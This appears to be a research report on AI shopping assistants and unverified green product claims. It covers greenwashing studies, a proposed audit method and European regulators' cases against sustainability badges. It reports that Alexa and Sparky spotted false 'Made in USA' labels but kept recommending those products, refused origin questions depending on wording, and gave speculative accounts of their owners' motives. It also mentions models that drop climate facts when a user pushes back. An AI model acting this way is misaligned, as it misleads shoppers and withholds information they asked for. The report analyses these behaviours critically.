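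Evidence from real platforms involves real sales but is harder to interpret. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* found that Amazon's AI-written review summaries gave fake reviews too much weight. After Amazon introduced the summaries, sellers who manipulated reviews gained more in sales rank than their competitors. The researchers had to infer which products had fake reviews, but they report the same pattern under several methods. *Soft Deception by Design* found that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, most of all for low-rated hotels and hotels with few reviews. This is the opposite of the drift towards neutral in the San Diego sample, so whether AI summaries make products look better than their reviews do probably depends on the product, the platform and the model. None of the three studies looked at environmental claims.

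### Do buyers discount a green claim without proof?

Vague or relayed green claims can do more damage if buyers will pay nearly as much for an unsupported claim as for a certificate. The best evidence that they will comes from a study of professional buyers that didn't involve AI. *An experimental study on the susceptibility of purchasing managers to greenwashing* (Khan and Hinterhuber, 2025) surveyed 465 purchasing managers, nearly all from seven EU countries. One group saw a laptop, safety gloves and copy paper with green claims but no proof, such as "100% carbon neutral" on the paper. The other group saw similar products with certification logos, including the FSC's on the paper. Both groups said how much more they would pay for these than for other products of the same kind, on a scale from nothing to 40%.

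| Product | Average extra price, claims without proof | Average extra price, certified | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 17.0% | 15.6% | 0.19 |
| Safety gloves | 15.1% | 15.5% | 0.75 |
| Copy paper | 15.0% | 12.9% | 0.06 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. A small study can miss a real difference, but this survey was large enough that it would very probably have found a large premium for certification over unproven green claims on these products. Rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published averages and spreads, put the premium for certified gloves at most about two percentage points above the premium for unproven ones. The limit is under one point for the laptop and practically zero for the paper.

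Khan and Hinterhuber conclude that the managers struggle to tell greenwashing from credible certification. But when they showed the product images to 211 purchasing managers in a preliminary test and asked directly whether each product was sustainable or greenwashed, most answered correctly. Apparently many professionals can spot an unsupported claim when asked to look for one, but do not take it into account when they name a price. If so, a shopper who trusts an assistant to check claims is worse off than these managers, who at least saw the product images themselves.

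The study has other limits. The prices were hypothetical, although participants were reminded to answer as if the money were real. Each manager saw only one kind of product, so none could compare a certified laptop with a greenwashed one side by side, as shoppers often can. No group saw products without a green message, so the 13 to 17% may partly reflect people's generosity in surveys. Some of the certifications were deliberately obscure. The laptop carried marks from lesser-known schemes, and several of the logos on the gloves concerned safety.

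### Green claims from a chatbot

Only one of these experiments put a green message in a chatbot's answer and measured intention to buy, and it found no significant effect. For *AI and Sustainability*, a master's thesis at NOVA University in Lisbon, Caetano (2025) recruited 121 people in the UK who often use chatbots. Each read a ChatGPT conversation that recommended products and either emphasized their environmental benefits or did not mention them. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to buy a vacuum cleaner was 4.69 among those who read about environmental benefits and 4.47 among those who did not.

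The first group had noticed the message, since they rated the products as clearly more sustainable, but they were not much keener to buy. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from a slight drop to an increase of about two-thirds of a point. Caetano also points out that a vacuum cleaner is a practical purchase that people may not associate with the environment.

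A more basic reason not to take much comfort from this result is that the participants had not asked for a green product. Someone who types "find me a certified rain jacket" has already made certification a condition of buying, so a false "certified" may decide which jacket they buy. The thesis also tested environmental benefits rather than a certificate. No one appears to have run the experiment that would settle the question, in which shoppers want a certified product and an assistant falsely claims to have found one.

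The thesis did find that people who trusted ChatGPT more, or thought it more accurate, were also more willing to buy. *Authenticity Over Automation* surveyed 379 British online shoppers who had recently bought products with eco-labels or green marketing. The more they believed that AI was involved in a brand's sustainability messages, the more authentic they found its claims. Shoppers who found the claims more authentic tended to trust the brand more, and those who trusted it more tended to have a stronger intention to buy green products. The link between trust and intention was weaker among shoppers who were more suspicious of greenwashing. These are correlations from a single survey, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. People who already like a brand may think well of everything it does, including its use of AI.

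Training in the subject may not protect people either. *Greenwashed AI reports were judged as credible* (White, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Auckland in which Ruth Dimes and Charl de Villiers had postgraduate students use ChatGPT to write a chief executive's statement to shareholders for a fictional forestry company. Other students then rated these statements alongside three real ones. The raters had studied sustainability reporting and greenwashing, yet they found the AI statements more credible and were more willing to invest in the company. A greenwashing-detection tool gave the AI texts high greenwashing scores, and the texts that students had edited scored no better than the raw output. The abstract of *The Impact of Generative AI on the Perpetuation and Detection of Greenwashing*, which seems to describe the same exercise, also reports that participants did little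 to reduce the greenwashing.

The comparison was not quite fair to the real companies because, as de Villiers acknowledges, they had actual problems to admit and a fictional company has none. The students may have preferred a company without bad news rather than the AI's style. White does not give the number of participants, and no rater stood to lose money. The texts also described a company's record, which is very different from a claim about a single product such as a jacket.

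### How to measure the true rate

A direct audit would start with the certifiers' registers, and it would need schemes whose records show whether a particular finished product is certified. Consumer NZ's *Unfashionable NZ clothing labels risk misleading consumers about their sustainability claims* describes T-shirts that the fashion brand Kate Sylvester marketed as GOTS-certified. One was made with fibre and yarn from GOTS suppliers, but the factories that made the garment were not accredited. Others were bought as finished shirts from a GOTS supplier, but an unaccredited business then printed designs on them. An auditor who only checked that the supplier was in the GOTS database would have marked both claims as true.

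Anyone can look up the number on a GOTS label, but Consumer NZ found three fashion brands advertising garments as certified without giving a number. An auditor who finds no number has reason to write to the certifier, because the claim may still be true. Registers can also be out of date, so the auditor should save a copy of the register on the day of the test and confirm every apparently false claim with the certifier before counting it.

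The sample should include certified products and several kinds of uncertified ones. Products with no green marketing would show how often an assistant invents a credential. Products with words like "eco-conscious" in the listing would show how often it treats a slogan as a credential. The most revealing group would probably be the near misses, such as an uncertified jacket from a brand that also sells certified ones, or a product whose certificate has lapsed. Which? has sorted the green claims in a large sample of listings, and an auditor could use similar methods to find products to test.

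The auditor then needs at least three questions for each product. The first might be neutral, such as what environmental credentials the jacket has, and the second leading, such as whether it is GOTS-certified. For the third, the auditor would request a certified rain jacket under $150 without naming the product, since many people shop this way. The auditor should put the questions to retailers' assistants, general-purpose assistants and AI overviews, in new sessions without stored preferences, and record whether each system searched the web. Each question should be asked more than once, because when Fractl asked several AI platforms the same buying question twice, roughly half of the recommended brands changed.

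To estimate a false-credit rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, an auditor needs about 1,800 uncertified products. Asking three questions about each product, five times over, on three systems would produce 81,000 answers. Software could ask the questions and pick out the passages that mention a credential, but people should check a random sample of its work and every alleged falsehood. A smaller audit could still be useful. If an assistant made no false claim about 300 randomly chosen uncertified products, its true rate would very probably be below 1%. Repeated questions about the same product do not count as extra products, because the answers will tend to share the same mistake.

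To tell invented, relayed and inflated claims apart, the auditor must also save the listing and any pages the assistant cited. Two people should classify the errors independently, without knowing which assistant produced them. They should have a separate category for answers such as "I could not confirm a certification", so that these don't count as errors.

The audit should report separately how many uncertified products the assistant credited with a certification, how many certified ones it missed, and what share of its certification claims were false. The last figure needs correcting because an auditor would probably include a far larger share of certified products than a shop normally stocks, to have enough to study. If half the products in the audit were certified, the assistant from the earlier illustration would make one false certification claim in nineteen. In a shop where only a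 tenth of the products are certified, it would make one in three.

Measuring the effect on buyers would take a second experiment, with people who say they want a certified product and have real money to spend. The researchers would show everyone the same two jackets at different prices and vary only the assistant's sentence about the more expensive one. The assistant could accurately say that the jacket has no certification, call it "eco-conscious" with or without attributing the term to the seller, or falsely say that it is certified. The researchers would have to tell participants the truth before they paid. Comparing how many people in each group chose the more expensive jacket would show how much an invented credential helps the seller, and whether attributing a claim to the seller affects buyers' choices.

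## What do assistants do with sellers' unverified green claims?

When an assistant repeats a green claim from a seller's listing, the claim is no more reliable than the listing. Most British listings with green claims give little evidence for them, and green wording is a poor guide to whether a product is certified. Nobody appears to have tested how assistants handle such listings. The closest test is American and concerns "Made in USA" labels.

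### How well listings support their green claims

Which?'s *How green are green claims?* describes in full the much larger exercise that the Argos sofa bed and the "carbon negative" dog food came from. In June 2024, Which? and the consultancy London Economics collected about 20,000 product listings from 32 websites. For most products, they used ordinary search terms and took the first few pages of results, as a shopper might. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 8,800 listings. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a green claim in 22% of these listings and in 46% of the food and drink listings. These figures exclude standard recycling labels and energy ratings.

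The researchers then chose 1,000 listings with green claims, in proportions that roughly matched British household spending. GPT-4o ran up to 24 checks on each, based on the Green Claims Code, guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In the results, published in July 2025, 84% of the listings failed at least one check, and 65% failed at least one on clarity. Of the 556 listings that used a vague term such as "sustainable", 88% did not explain or justify it. One of these, for a soft toy at Argos, described the filling as "environmentally friendly".

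The 88% applies only to listings with vague terms, but it still amounts to 487 of the 1,000 listings. An assistant that looks up a product with green marketing therefore has roughly an even chance of finding a green adjective that the seller has not explained. In 569 listings, the description contained no evidence for the green claims, and 549 of those also had no link, QR code or reference to evidence. Of the 332 listings with an environmental logo or badge, 70% showed one that was neither a recognisable certification nor explained in the text.

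A claim that failed the check could still be true, because the study measures how often sellers fail to support their green claims. GPT-4o could notice when a listing contradicted itself, but it could not find out whether a claim was true. The researchers thought even a human reviewer could rarely do so, because the necessary information is usually private. They also gave up on testing whether listings left out important facts, since the model could not reliably tell what was missing. The share of claims that are untrue could be much lower than 84%, but the data do not provide a figure.

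The percentages are also approximate, because a language model did the marking. In a pilot with 38 products, a panel of 24 consumers answered the same questions as GPT-4o, and the two agreed at least 75% of the time on 32 of the 45 questions. The researchers later discarded two checks on which the model was too strict. They reviewed 5% of the final sample by hand and found that the model had identified green claims with 82% accuracy. It usually erred by including claims that should not have counted, which the researchers searched for and corrected. Errors of this size could move the 88% by several points but could hardly make it small.

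In 2021, the CMA and its counterparts in other countries estimated that 40% of green claims worldwide could mislead consumers. That estimate still circulates but is now mostly of historical interest. It isn't comparable with the 84%, which counts listings that failed any check, including minor ones, whereas the 40% was a judgement about claims that might mislead. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the problem has doubled since 2021.

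When an assistant summarises a listing, it can leave out the evidence for a green claim. Ocado's organic vine tomatoes passed every check because the listing named the certification body, gave its number and showed the logo of the Soil Association, a British organic certifier. Next's website described a Seasalt Cornwall blazer as organic cotton but gave no certification or percentage. An assistant that calls both products "organic" repeats each seller accurately but omits the only information that would let a buyer tell a supported claim from an unsupported one.

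### Do green words go with certificates?

Unexplained green words would matter less if sellers used them mainly for certified products. Andersin (2026) tested this in *From Sustainability Claims to Certified Sustainability*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland. The thesis covers about 2.6 million items of clothing from GreenDB, a public research database of products from British, French and German web shops. Andersin searched the product descriptions for terms such as "sustainable" and "eco-friendly", and counted an item as certified if its record named at least one certification.

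| Market | Items with a green term | Share certified, with a green term | Share certified, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 21,848 | 66% | 48% |
| France | 48,746 | 58% | 51% |
| Germany | 256,257 | 24% | 16% |
| All three | 326,851 | 32% | 23% |

Green terms are only weakly associated with certification. Andersin's main result is that a green term raises the odds of certification by 64%, after adjusting for differences between the three markets. The increase in probability is smaller. Across the whole data set, 32% of items with a green term were certified, compared with 23% of items without one, which makes certification about 1.4 times as likely. Andersin also trained statistical models to predict certification from the green terms, and they did no better than guessing.

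About 68% of the items with a green term had no named certification, so an assistant that took such a term as a sign of certification would have been wrong about two times in three.

The true proportion is probably somewhat lower. GreenDB lists many certifications as "unknown" or "unavailable", which the thesis treats as uncertified, and some descriptions mention certificates that are missing from the record. The list of terms was also crude. It included "green", which often just means the colour in descriptions of clothes, and the French "durable", which can mean either sustainable or long-lasting. It also included "organic" and "recycled", which are more specific than "eco-friendly" and may appear more often on certified goods.

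Two further problems are harder to correct for. Andersin counted any certificate, even one unrelated to the claim in the description. And an uncertified garment may still deserve its green description, since some makers of decent products don't pay for certification. The thesis does show that a seller's green description is weak evidence that a garment is certified, but it can't show how much greenwashing there is in these shops, and Andersin doesn't say that it does.

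### Alexa, Sparky and "Made in USA"

A careful assistant would present green wording in a listing as the seller's unverified claim. The best evidence on whether retailers' assistants are this careful comes from a dispute over where products were made.

In July 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, wrote to Amazon and Walmart about outside sellers on their marketplaces who appeared to be making deceptive "Made in USA" claims. Under American rules, a product advertised with this claim must be "all or virtually all" made in the country. The FTC noted that false claims might also breach the marketplaces' own terms. It asked both companies to monitor, identify and act against such sellers, according to PPC Land's *Amazon Alexa dodges Made in USA queries Khan linked report finds*. The FTC also said it had not assessed whether Amazon or Walmart had broken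 the law themselves.

A year later, *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026), by two researchers at Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, examined how Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky handled such products. The researchers looked for items that had "Made in USA" in the title or listing but also gave the place of origin as another country or "imported", then asked the assistants about them.

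Both assistants could identify the contradictions when asked but kept recommending or displaying some of the products, according to *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools* (Callahan, 2026). In one exchange, Alexa acknowledged that a product comparison chart on Amazon had wrongly labelled a batch of T-shirts as American-made. The researchers found dozens of mislabelled products and wrote that the number was limited only by the time they had, according to *Walmart and Amazon's AI Chatbots Can Spot 'Made in USA' Fraud* (Adams, 2026), an article for a group that campaigns for American manufacturers.

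They also found that whether Alexa refused depended on the wording of the question. When they asked for fly-fishing reels made in the USA, Alexa said it did not have access to that information, but when they asked for reels made in China, it gave a detailed list with recommendations. When they changed "made in the USA" to "in the USA", it listed American reels. The Wall Street Journal's Leadership Institute reproduced the pattern.

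The institute had a similar experience with Sparky, which first declined to judge how reliable the "Made in USA" claims were for products in a shopping cart. After the reporters reworded the request, it ranked the same products from "high confidence" to "low confidence/likely not U.S. made". It said it could not verify the claims with certainty and advised checking the specifications on each product page.

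Amazon disputes the conclusions. It told several news outlets that it does not intentionally withhold information about products' origin, that product pages show the country when the manufacturer or seller has supplied it, and that it is working to improve Alexa's answers. In September it added that Alexa currently sends people to the product page when they ask where something was made, and that this helps ensure accuracy (Asianet Newsable, *Amazon, Walmart Face FTC Probe Call Over AI Chatbots*). Walmart declined to comment, according to TechSpot's *Senators urge FTC to investigate whether Amazon and Walmart chatbots obscure* (2026).

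Senators Tammy Baldwin and Rick Scott called on the FTC to investigate, Singh (2026) reported on 17 September in *Amazon, Walmart chatbots attract senator ire over 'made in USA' label snags*. Six days later they were still waiting for a substantive reply, according to Rothauser (2026) in *Sens. Await FTC Reply On Amazon, Walmart Shopping Bots*.

The Columbia findings come from selected interactions, so they show that both assistants can catch a contradiction, but not how often they miss one or wrongly accuse an honest seller. Meyer and Harris conclude that "Made in USA" fraud appears to be common on both platforms, but a few dozen examples cannot establish how common it is on marketplaces of that size. A mismatch also doesn't prove fraud. If a listing has "Made in USA" in the title and "imported" in the specifications, the title may be correct, and whoever filled in the specifications may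 have made a mistake.

### From flags to green leaves

Unlike most green claims, a false claim about a product's origin can often be checked against the listing itself. Listings often have a separate entry for the country of origin, which may contradict the title. They usually don't show which certifications a product lacks, and product feeds may have no field for certifications at all.

An assistant can still catch some false or inflated green claims from the listing alone. If the example jacket's title were "recycled polyester jacket" but its details gave the recycled share as 30%, an assistant that can compare the two should notice the mismatch. A GOTS claim for the same jacket would be harder to catch, because only a reader who knows the standard's rules would see that the fibre content contradicts it. The claim about the printed T-shirts that Consumer NZ investigated was harder still,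 because a listing could be internally consistent without mentioning the unaccredited printer.

The British data give a rough idea of how many green claims are contradicted and how many are unsupported. Two of the checks that Which? used are close to the Columbia test. In 17 listings the seller's own caveats contradicted the green claim, and 68 listings presented the whole product as recyclable when it was not. At most, then, 85 of the 1,000 listings failed either check, while 549 neither gave evidence for their claims nor said where to find it. An assistant that only looked for contradictions would miss most of the green claims that a shopper has reason to doubt.

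An assistant can help a shopper without proving a claim false. It can point out that the seller calls the jacket "eco-conscious" and gives no reason. This requires no outside source, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in effect did it for 1,000 listings. A couple of years earlier, such an analysis would have taken a large effort by human reviewers, according to London Economics' *Novel analysis of green claims made on products* (2025). Getting sensible answers took several rounds of adjustment, so a shop could not simply switch the feature on. But today's assistants run on much stronger models and could very likely learn to notice when a seller uses such a term without explaining it.

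The Columbia result that probably carries over best is that assistants can do more to check a label when asked than they do unprompted. A shopper who suspects a label can ask about it, but one who trusts it has no reason to ask and will see the product recommended without a warning. If retailers' assistants treat green claims the same way, the people most likely to be misled are those who take "eco-conscious" at face value.

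The refusals are less likely to carry over to green claims. For "Made in USA", the immediate complaint was that Alexa would not answer. With green claims, the greater danger is that an assistant answers too readily, in the seller's words, because most green words are pleasant and vague, and the software is unlikely to flag them. Nobody seems to have tried the reel experiment with "certified organic" or "carbon neutral". PPC Land suggests that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may answer questions about origin more readily than the shops' own assistants because they lack the shops' commercial incentives, but it cites no test of this. A readier answer would not necessarily be more accurate.

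### Is the silence a business choice?

Meyer and Harris believe the assistants' behaviour reflects the two companies' interests. They describe Alexa's refusal as an "engineered block" and write that Amazon has tuned its AI to protect the visibility of Chinese-made goods. "Hiding it was a choice", Meyer told Baratta, a writer for The American Prospect.

Part of the researchers' evidence is the chatbots' own replies. *Study Says Amazon, Walmart Suppress American Made* (Steiner, 2026) reports that Alexa told them 40 to 50% of Amazon's active sellers are based in China and that a filter for American goods would visibly direct shoppers away from those sellers. When the researchers asked Sparky why it did not flag suspicious labels, it replied that the FTC usually pursues manufacturers, not retailers, and called this "a business calculation, not a legal justification". Inside Retail's *Amazon,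 Walmart AI detect 'made in USA' fraud but do not flag* and most other coverage repeated that remark.

These statements are weak evidence of what Amazon or Walmart intended. There is no sign that either company gave its assistant any information about why the company designed it as it did. A language model asked why a large retailer tolerates false labels will produce a plausible explanation, and it can draw on plenty of public criticism of Amazon and Walmart. The question also encourages such an answer by assuming that the retailer has a reason for not acting. Models that abandon well-established climate facts when a user objects are also unlikely to be reliable sources on their owners' strategy.

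Statements that suit the companies call for the same skepticism. Sparky told the Wall Street Journal's reporters that its earlier refusal had been "overly cautious", which PPC Land takes as a sign that caution was the likely cause. But Sparky has no better access to the reasons for its refusals than to Walmart's business plans, so this explanation deserves no more weight than its remark about a business calculation.

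The assistants' behavior is better evidence than their explanations of it. Alexa refused a request for American reels, answered the same request for Chinese ones, and produced the American reels once the researchers dropped the word "made". If the data had been missing, the rewording would not have helped. Random variation is also unlikely, since others got the same result. Most likely, a rule or some training makes Alexa refuse requests with the phrase "made in the USA", so somebody at Amazon probably did make a choice.

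Their reason could have been legal caution, though. "Made in USA" is a regulated claim that can bring civil penalties, and the FTC had written to Amazon about it in 2025. A company in that position might well stop its assistant from vouching for the phrase. It would have much less reason to worry about "made in China", which few sellers claim falsely to attract American buyers, so legal caution would also explain why requests for Chinese goods got a full answer. Amazon said in September that it sends people to the product page for accuracy, which is consistent with legal caution but does not explain why the two requests were treated differently.

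Asking for reels made in Germany or Japan could help separate the two explanations. If Amazon wanted to protect its Chinese sellers, these requests should also meet resistance, because they too would lead shoppers elsewhere. If it was worried about American law, only requests using the American phrase should. Callahan reports that Alexa recommended products made in "other countries", which would favour the legal explanation, but China is the only example given in accounts of the study. The test would not be conclusive, since American goods may be the only alternative that poses much threat to Chinese sellers.

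The failure to warn shoppers may need no hidden motive. Companies build these assistants to answer questions and recommend products. A system that volunteered warnings would have to compare fields across an enormous catalogue and would sometimes accuse honest sellers. These drawbacks are real but not prohibitive for Amazon, which already runs automatic checks on products in its green leaf programme. Both companies have known about the false origin labels since at least the FTC's letters, so the absence of warnings is a choice in the sense that they gave priority to other things.

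Walmart also has a commercial incentive not to add warnings, because a warning next to a product can only reduce the chance of selling it. Its US chief executive, David Guggina, has said that customers who use Sparky spend about 35% more per order than others. Part of that gap may be because people with large orders are more likely to use the assistant, but the figure shows what Walmart hopes to gain. The incentive applies as much to green claims as to flags, while the theory about Chinese sellers applies less to green claims because sellers everywhere use green adjectives.

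The sources of this argument also call for some caution. Lina Khan, who co-founded the Columbia centre, sued Amazon when she chaired the FTC, and Meyer was the agency's chief technologist under her. McMullan (2026), in *AAM Asks the FTC to Investigate Whether AI Shopping Tools Are Ignoring*, repeats the report's harshest conclusions on behalf of the campaign group that also published Adams's article. These ties don't make the observations wrong, and anyone with an account could repeat the reel test. But they do mean that the inference about motive needs evidence from outside the chatbots, such as the instructions that Amazon and Walmart give their assistants or internal records of why the companies chose those instructions. Meyer and Harris also accuse both companies of breaking public commitments to document and disclose how their AI tools work, which could have settled much of the argument.

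## Why did regulators object to green badges on travel and fashion platforms?

Booking sites and fashion shops used to mark products as sustainable with labels such as a green leaf. Since 2022, European authorities have pushed several large companies to drop or rewrite such claims. None of these cases concerned AI answers, but someone who asks an assistant for a sustainable hotel wants a similarly short verdict. The authorities explained in some detail why a leaf or the word "sustainable" could mislead a buyer, and most of their reasons also apply to an assistant's written answer.

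### Booking.com's leaves

Booking.com introduced its Travel Sustainable badge in November 2021. The launch announcement, *Booking.com Launches First-of-its-Kind Travel Sustainable Badge to Lead Industry* (2021), describes 32 practices properties could adopt, from eliminating single-use plastic toiletries to running entirely on renewable energy. Booking.com worked with a consultancy to weight each practice by its likely impact. It also considered a property's size and location, so that saving water counted for more in drought-prone places. Properties that scored above a threshold got the badge. Those with any of 37 accepted certifications got it automatically, according to *Pledge formulated by Booking.com (1)*, which the company submitted to an EU tourism platform. The pledge presents the badge as a way to include small hotels that cannot afford certification.

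More than 100,000 properties had the badge by April 2022, according to the travel news site Skift, and more than 500,000 had it by 2023, according to PhocusWire. In November 2022 the company divided the badge into levels, which it described in *Booking.com Celebrates One Year of Travel Sustainable with New Product Features* (2022). Properties with "some impactful" practices would get one leaf (level 1), those with "considerable" investment and effort two leaves (level 2), and those with "large" investment and effort three (level 3). Certified properties ranked above level 3, which is presumably what the score "3+" meant.

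When the programme ended, only about 16,500 properties displayed a third-party certification on Booking.com. If the number of properties with a badge had not changed since 2023, that was roughly 3% of them. Nearly all the badges therefore depended on Booking.com's scoring of practices that the properties had reported.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) published four objections. It found the name "Travel Sustainable" possibly misleading because it wrongly implied that both the journey and the stay were sustainable, an impression the leaf reinforced. Efficient lighting may make a hotel less harmful than others, but it doesn't make a holiday there sustainable.

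ACM also objected that consumers could not tell what the scores measured. Booking.com had put details of the criteria in a handbook for the properties, but ACM thought the programme's general page did not explain them clearly enough.

Hotels received credit for some practices that did not merit it. ACM gave the example of eliminating single-use plastic, which it said took no additional effort because EU law already prohibited such plastic. This objection is strongest inside the EU, since some properties elsewhere may have been doing more than their own law required. By November 2022, the badge was also on 19,160 properties in Brazil and 15,743 in India.

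The last objection was that travellers could think a hotel without a leaf had made no environmental effort, when it had merely not joined the programme.

Booking.com took the programme offline worldwide on 25 March 2024. It committed to stop using the name, scores and leaves, and told ACM that it was working on a system based on third-party certification. ACM described conversations that led to a voluntary withdrawal and announced no fine, although Osborne Clarke's *Dutch consumer protection authority homes in on green claims in travel sector* (2024) calls the outcome a "ruling".

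The company's page *How we display more sustainable choices to travellers* doesn't mention ACM and calls the new approach "an evolution" in anticipation of legislation. A spokesperson told Skift that the work was not changing and that its display would change "slightly". This is partly fair, since hotels could still list their own practices on their pages. But about 16,500 certification labels replaced half a million badges, which is more than a slight change for travellers who used the leaf to choose a hotel.

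Unlike the leaves, the new label names a certification whose requirements a traveller can look up. It does less to address ACM's last objection, because a guesthouse that has solar panels but can't pay for an audit now gets no label and won't appear when a traveller uses the certification filter.

### Zalando's flag

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, put a sustainability flag on some products and icons such as a leaf or a tree beside them. Shoppers could also filter searches by "sustainability". In April 2022, consumer authorities led by those of Germany, Denmark, Norway and Sweden began a coordinated action under EU rules for cross-border cases. The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, had investigated six clothing companies and dealt with H&M and Decathlon itself through formal decisions on their commitments, according to its *Zalando to remove misleading sustainability claims following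 intervention of European authorities*. It could not do this with companies based abroad, so it had asked the German authority to act against Zalando.

The action ended with commitments from Zalando, which the Commission announced in *Zalando commits to provide clearer information for consumer following EU action* (2024). Zalando would stop showing the misleading icons from 15 April 2024. It also agreed to remove the flag from every page and to stop using "sustainability" and other unjustified terms, including in the filter. Product pages would instead give specific information, such as the percentage of recycled material, and shoppers could filter by specific product qualities. Zalando would replace its general sustainability page with two new pages, one about product standards and one about its own strategy. Any remaining claims had to concern aspects that matter for the environment.

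Booking.com switched to relying on a certifier's judgement instead of its own. Zalando replaced its judgement with factual information, so the example jacket's page would drop the leaf symbol and give the recycled share as 30%, leaving shoppers to decide whether that is a lot.

Zalando called the result a "mutual agreement" in a statement quoted in ESG Today's *Zalando to Remove Misleading Product Sustainability Claims in Deal with EU Commission*, and said the authorities had discontinued the proceedings on the condition that it implemented the agreement. The company had to report on its progress, and the authorities could still fine it if it fell short.

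### What may a "recycled" filter show?

In Britain, the CMA began investigating ASOS, Boohoo and Asda's clothing brand George in July 2022. The CMA's *Fashion greenwashing* lists its concerns about collections with names such as "Responsible edit" and "George for Good". Some products in them might contain as little as 20% recycled fabric, and some might not meet the shop's own criteria. All three companies signed undertakings in March 2024.

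The rules on filters are especially relevant to AI because an assistant asked for recycled trousers acts as a filter. According to the CMA's announcement, a filter for "recycled" trousers should show only trousers made "predominantly" from recycled materials. The undertaking ASOS signed is stricter: it bars the company from calling a product "recycled" or "organic", in a filter or anywhere else, unless the share of other fibres is negligible. Trousers with 60% recycled fibre might therefore meet the standard in the CMA's summary but not the one in ASOS's undertaking, and the example jacket meets neither.

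ASOS also agreed to explain the basis of comparisons such as "more sustainable" unless it is obvious, and to state the percentage whenever it says a product contains recycled or organic fibre. It may not use an accreditation scheme to promote a product unless the accreditation relates to that product. This restriction applies to programmes in which a purchase supports better farming somewhere in the supply chain, but the garment itself may contain none of the resulting fibre.

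Every week, ASOS must run an automated check on at least 5% of its new listings that carry environmental claims, and it has five working days to correct or remove a misleading claim. Suppliers of its own brands must provide certificates. Suppliers of other brands may instead fill in a questionnaire about how they verify their claims, so the undertaking still relies partly on self-reporting. The undertaking doesn't cover claims that independent sellers make on ASOS Marketplace.

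The companies admitted no wrongdoing in the undertakings, and the CMA noted that only a court could decide whether they had broken the law. Boohoo said it had "not intentionally misled customers", according to the BBC's *Asos, Boohoo and George promise 'clear and accurate' eco-claims*.

### Averages and offsets

Environmental claims that use precise figures can mislead as much as vague ones. The Higg Materials Sustainability Index, an industry tool, compares materials such as organic cotton with their conventional equivalents. The Norwegian outdoor brand Norrøna showed shoppers data from the index next to organic cotton garments. In June 2022, Norway's consumer authority concluded that this marketing was misleading and prohibited.

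In its *Guidance to the Sustainable Apparel Coalition*, the Norwegian Consumer Authority objected mainly that the figures were global averages for a material, while shoppers would take them to describe the garment in front of them. The authority also found some of the data outdated. Two of the underlying studies, from 2012 and 2014, were not meant to support a comparison between organic and conventional cotton. The scores covered only four kinds of impact, up to the point where the fabric was ready, so they left out washing and disposal. The data therefore could not support a claim about one product, though this does not show that organic cotton is no better than ordinary cotton.

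The authority also wrote to the index's owner, the Sustainable Apparel Coalition. In that letter, *Misleading marketing of organic cotton garments using Higg MSI data* (2022), it warned that the coalition could face economic sanctions as an accessory if similar breaches turned up after 1 September 2022. It also cautioned H&M, which used or planned to use the same data. According to *Consumer authorities issue guidance on environmental claims to the textile industry*, the coalition suspended the use of the data in consumer marketing and asked for advice, and the Norwegian and Dutch authorities responded with joint guidance that is not legally binding. OsloMet, a Norwegian university, reports that the index and the coalition both later changed their names.

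The dispute with airlines was about what a passenger's extra payment achieves. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained in June 2023, and a coordinated action followed in 2024. In November 2025, 21 airlines, including Ryanair, Lufthansa and Air France, agreed to stop claiming that contributions to climate projects or alternative fuels could neutralise, offset or directly reduce a specific flight's emissions. *Twenty-one European airlines agree to modify their practices regarding environmental claims* (2025), a notice from Iceland's consumer agency, Neytendastofa, adds that the commitments discussed with the airlines included avoiding vague green language and showing clearly how they calculate emissions. National authorities are to monitor the airlines, which is warranted because BEUC (2025) had found greenwashing "still rife" in the sector that June.

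### Amazon's leaf in court

Amazon's Climate Pledge Friendly badge already relies on certification, the remedy that Booking.com adopted. Consumers in four American states still sued over the badge in March 2025, in a proposed class action about Amazon Basics paper products. According to Kelley Drye's *Amazon Hit With Greenwashing Lawsuit*, their central allegation is that the leaf and the programme's logo suggest sustainable forestry, although Amazon's suppliers clear-cut and burn centuries-old forests. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025) also objects to Amazon's unqualified use of the FSC logo and to identical environmental claims for products with very different supply chains.

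Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case and argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly described any deception. The plaintiffs replied that third-party forestry certifications do not justify dismissal, according to Law360's *Ramos et al v. Amazon.com Inc*. In late October 2026, Climate Litigation Database's *Ramos v. Amazon.com, Inc* listed no ruling, so the allegations remain untested.

The case concerns whether a genuine certificate can still mislead, which matters for any assistant that tells users a product has the leaf badge. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the badge. Its *Products you can trust* cites an analysis, which the company published, in which products' sales rose by an average of 12% in the first year after they joined the programme.

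*Amazon accused of 'greenwashing' seafood products* (Seattle Times, 2026) reports a second proposed class action, over descriptions such as "responsibly sourced". The article does not link the case to the leaf badge.

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has banned sustainability labels not backed by a certification scheme or a public authority. No authority appears to have announced a decision on a platform's badge under the new rule by early December, but some companies had prepared for it. From mid-August, Amazon warned suppliers that it would deactivate listings with prohibited green claims, including home-made seals, according to Amalytix (2026), which sells software for cleaning up such listings. Lufthansa renamed its "Green Fare" the "Impact Fare" (Lewis Silkin, *The Green Claims Directive Is Dead*, 2026), though the new name is no more informative about the flight.

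### Which outcomes were rulings?

Most of the badge cases ended in promises. The firmer decisions mostly concern advertising claims, and two of them came from courts.

| Case | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Norrøna, June 2022 | Authority found the use of Higg data misleading and prohibited | Regulator's finding |
| Zalando, February 2024 | Removal of flag and icons | Negotiated commitment |
| Booking.com, March 2024 | Withdrawal of name, scores and leaves | Negotiated commitment |
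| ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda, March 2024 | Signed undertakings, no admission | Negotiated commitment |
| KLM, March 2024 | Dutch court found green claims misleading and unlawful | Court ruling |
| Lufthansa, 2025 | German court barred deceptive advertising of carbon offsets | Court ruling |
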